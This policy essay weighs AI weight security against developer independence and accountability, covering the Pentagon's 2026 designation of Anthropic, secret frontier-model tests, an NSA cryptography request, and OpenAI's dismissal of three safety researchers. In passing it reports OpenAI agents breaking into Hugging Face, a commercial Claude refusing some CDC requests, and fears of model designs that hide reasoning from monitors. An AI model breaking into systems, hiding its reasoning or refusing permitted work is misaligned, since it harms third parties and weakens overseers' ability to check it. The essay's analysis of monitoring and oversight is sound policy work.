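The bills that Amodei endorsed in November would not create a security obligation for AI developers. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) names them as the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act, all of which concern controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. They would make it harder for a Chinese company to use stolen weights but would not help prevent the theft. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban "superintelligent" AI permanently, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports. A ban would prevent theft of the most dangerous weights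 by ensuring that nobody trained them, but it would not change how today's models are protected. A legislator who agreed with Neuberger would have to draft a new bill or add a security standard to one of the broader AI bills.

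## Developers' independence and public accountability

A government that briefs a developer, vets its staff and inspects its networks also gains power over it. Officials can withdraw their help from a company that displeases them. Secrecy can hide both the government's and the company's mistakes from the public. Strict security can stop employees and outside evaluators from warning anyone about a dangerous model. Events in 2026 gave some support to all three concerns.

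### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

At the start of 2026, Anthropic was unusually close to America's security agencies for such a young company. Intelligence and defence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency had given the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

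In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI would make possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself.

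On 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Designation would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security, even though using the act would imply that it was indispensable.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred the military's contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

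On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum that an official wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. The official warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but the evidence showed that the company cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The official also cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. The day after the designation, the same official emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

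The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, partly because it was applying a different law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive.

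The two courts also disagreed about free speech. The Washington majority thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

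In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), expects the court to agree because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Both decisions stand in the meantime. The California court has permanently blocked the wider bans, but the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, 2026).

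The Pentagon's worry is reasonable, because a commander has to know whether a system will work, and nobody can tell from a model's weights exactly what it will refuse to do. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier that controls lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. There is also a democratic argument that elected leaders, not suppliers, should decide how the armed forces fight.

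These are good reasons not to buy Claude for weapons, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. But they do not explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude, or why a company that sells boots to the army could not use it for accounting.

### What the dispute means for threat warnings

No public evidence suggests that an agency withheld a threat warning from Anthropic during the dispute. Senior White House officials discussed cooperation on Mythos with Amodei in April, and news reports that month said the NSA was starting to use the model. The government evidently still wanted Anthropic's cooperation. A smaller developer, with no model that the agencies needed, would have less protection against having warnings withheld.

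But the dispute spread quickly through agencies that a developer might depend on for its security. The Department of Homeland Security, the parent of CISA, blocked its staff from using Claude. The Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency told Anthropic to stop work. The Pentagon itself granted Anthropic's facility clearance, and a company can keep such a clearance only while it has a reason to see classified material. A company that loses its classified contracts can therefore lose its clearance later, even if no official decides to punish it that way.

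Courts are little help when the government retaliates by withholding briefings, because a company cannot challenge the loss of a briefing it never knew about. Anthropic could challenge the designation because it was public, and it won a temporary order in California 17 days after suing.

Fear of losing help may also be enough to change a company's behaviour. Lyskawa's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* (2026) reported after the appeals decision that contractors might become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that a company just designated a supply-chain risk has little leverage to refuse the government's "voluntary" requests.

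Refusing briefings would not solve the problem, because it would leave a developer with no warnings at all, which is the outcome it feared. Published rules might help more. RUSI points out that without a common standard each developer negotiates with the government alone, and that shared rules would make it easier to resist pressure. A security obligation with fixed terms could therefore leave a developer more independent than a series of private favours would.

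### Secret tests and a secret discovery

The framework that the White House discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic for testing frontier models remains unpublished. Safety advocates object to the secrecy, and a Semafor columnist concedes that nobody would accept secret tests for new medicines or cars. But the columnist argues that there is little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. In the columnist's account, the tests mainly give the government an early look at new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. If so, the public should not take a government test as evidence that a model is safe.

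The government could keep the test questions secret and still publish which models it tests, who judges the results and what happens if a model does poorly. The European Union has published more of its arrangements. RUSI notes that the AI Act sets out the EU AI Office's powers to demand information and evaluate models.

A harder case arose in December 2026. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their research on cryptography, the mathematics behind encryption. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request, to limit such work to small teams that coordinate closely with the agency.

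In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, had promptly reported them to the government, and were consulting it about what to disclose and when. They announced no pause, and argued that "slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries". Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws* reports that they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

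The case for secrecy is strong here, because a published method might help attackers before banks and websites can replace their encryption. By contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* had openly described two other attacks in July, neither of which affected a system in use.

However, secrecy makes mistakes harder to catch. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone can check a complete attack by running the code. Human experts often need to check a subtler result, such as a faster way to attack a cipher, even when a computer has checked the proof, because the proof may be of the wrong statement. If the finding is secret, only the few people allowed to see it can look for such errors. At least one other government has looked at this discovery. HeadTopics quotes Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National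 Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calling it new and valid.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, so it could gain if a weakness stayed secret. Its conduct so far does not suggest that motive, because it publicly urged everyone to move to stronger encryption, which would remove the advantage. But the public learned of its request to the companies from newspapers, and without those reports outsiders could not have asked whether the request was justified.

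### Whether governments keep secrets better

Proposals to put weights under government protection depend on agencies being good at protecting files, and the CIA has failed at this. Joshua Schulte, a software engineer at the agency, copied its hacking tools in 2016, and the CIA discovered the theft only when WikiLeaks began publishing them in 2017. An internal CIA review that year estimated the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, and the upper figure is larger than many frontier models. The review found that staff had shared administrators' passwords and that Schulte's unit had no effective controls on removable disks. It also concluded that if the thief had secretly given the files to a foreign state, the agency might still not have known.

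This was one careless unit, but it shows why a government data centre for frontier models should have to withstand the same test attacks as a private one.

Some critics of official secrecy want more of it for AI models. Arnold, a political scientist who has written at length about the harms of excessive government secrecy, wants the state to enforce secrecy for the weights and novel methods of medium-risk models, while developers still disclose their safety evaluations. Arnold would treat high-risk models and the methods for building them as state secrets. That could make it a crime for an engineer to describe a dangerous design to an outside expert.

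### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had all worked on keeping AI models open to monitoring. Current models write out much of their reasoning before they answer, which lets people check what a model is trying to do. The researchers feared that new designs would hide this reasoning.

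*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, gives the most detailed account. On 1 September the technology site The Information reported that an OpenAI model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the company. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to the site.

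OpenAI said that the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. In its statement, included in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. OpenAI did not explain what the breach was.

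The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. Korbak was the company's main technical contact with METR, a non-profit investigating how OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR and had put nothing in writing. Balesni had removed company secrets from a safety proposal before sending it to Greenblatt, and said OpenAI had authorised the contact. Wang said OpenAI had cited repeated access to an executive's email, but that she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

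The public evidence does not show which account is right. OpenAI had a legitimate interest in finding the leak, because someone who stole the weights would also need the model's design. But when a company gives no written reasons, other employees have to guess what is forbidden, and cautious people will assume that much is. Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups, which would be a loss even if every dismissal was justified.

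### Secrets about weights and secrets about risks

Much of this conflict is avoidable, because a thief and a safety evaluator usually want different information.

| Information | Value to a thief | Value to evaluators and the public | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Very high | Low, if evaluators can use the model | Keep secret |
| Holes in the developer's defences | High until repaired | Some | Tell inspectors at once and publish a summary after repair |
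| The model's design | Moderate to high | High if it makes the model harder to monitor | Publish the effect but not the design |
| Results of safety tests | Usually low | High | Publish, without instructions for causing harm |
| The fact that a theft happened | Low | High | Report at once and publish when it would not harm the investigation |

Disclosure is difficult when it concerns a model's design. Whether a model writes out its reasoning matters to everyone who has to trust it, but the technique behind a design change may be a valuable secret. A developer can disclose that its next model will be harder to monitor, and by how much, without explaining how the model works. Someone outside the developer still has to check that the disclosure is accurate.

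Access for such checks is growing but incomplete. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic agreed to give METR staff access similar to an employee's and told its own employees to share information with them, except in categories such as model designs. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, but METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Neither arrangement would let METR tell the public everything it needs to know about a new design that hides a model's reasoning.

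### Keeping protection separate from control

Aviation offers a good model for separating the agency that helps from the one that punishes. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American pilots, began collecting confidential reports of their mistakes. It soon handed the job to NASA, because pilots were more likely to confide in an agency that could not take away their licences. NASA removes names before it shares the reports, and the FAA does not use them to punish pilots unless they involve accidents or crimes.

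Britain's NCSC works in a similar way. It helps companies after cyberattacks and does not pass what it learns to the data-protection regulator without first seeking the company's consent. Although the NCSC is separate from the regulator, it is part of an intelligence agency.

In the United States, the agency that warns developers should not also be their military customer or regulator. CISA comes closest to meeting this standard, but using a separate agency offers limited protection when the same president directs all of the agencies, as Homeland Security's response to the Anthropic order showed. Congress would have to require the agency to brief large developers equally and to record its reasons for leaving any of them out.

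A law can also limit what officials do with the information they receive. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 generally bars the use of companies' protected submissions in civil lawsuits and makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose them improperly. A similar law for AI developers could forbid agencies from using a company's security reports in contract disputes or export decisions. It should make an exception for evidence of serious crime, so a company could not hide wrongdoing by reporting it first.

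Independent reviewers with security clearances can examine secrets that the public cannot. From 2010, cleared staff at a centre in England examined equipment and software from the Chinese company Huawei, and an oversight board published yearly reports on their work. In 2019 the board reported serious engineering faults and said it could give only limited assurance about security. It did this without publishing Huawei's code. AI reviewers could report in the same way on a model's design or a developer's defences, but they would need an employer more independent of the developer, because Huawei employed the centre's staff.

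The agencies need oversight too. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose members had access to classified files, concluded that the NSA's mass collection of Americans' phone records lacked a sound legal basis. Congress ended the collection the following year. But in January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving it with too few members to act. Reviewers of AI security would be better protected from such removals if Congress appointed some of them or gave the work to the Government Accountability Office.

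Congress needs regular reports as well as occasional notices. One of the laws behind Anthropic's designation required Hegseth to inform congressional committees, but Lin found that his letters to them did not describe what milder measures the Pentagon had considered. A better model is a 2019 law that requires the intelligence agencies to report each year on the software flaws they have found, with some figures unclassified. The figures for 2023 showed that the government had disclosed 39 flaws to software makers or the public, but not how many it had kept for its own use. A yearly report on AI security could give the number of warnings sent, developers left out and requests to restrict research, with the details in a classified annex.

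Employees need a lawful way to report danger when the evidence is secret. Intelligence staff have had one since 1998, when Congress set up a procedure for taking classified complaints to an inspector general and then to the intelligence committees. A 2016 law protects people who disclose company secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. It does not cover disclosures to outside evaluators such as METR, or reports of dangers that involve no violation of the law, and the OpenAI dispute was largely about these kinds of communication. Congress could extend the protection to disclosures to approved evaluators and to reports of serious safety risks, while still forbidding anyone to hand over the weights.
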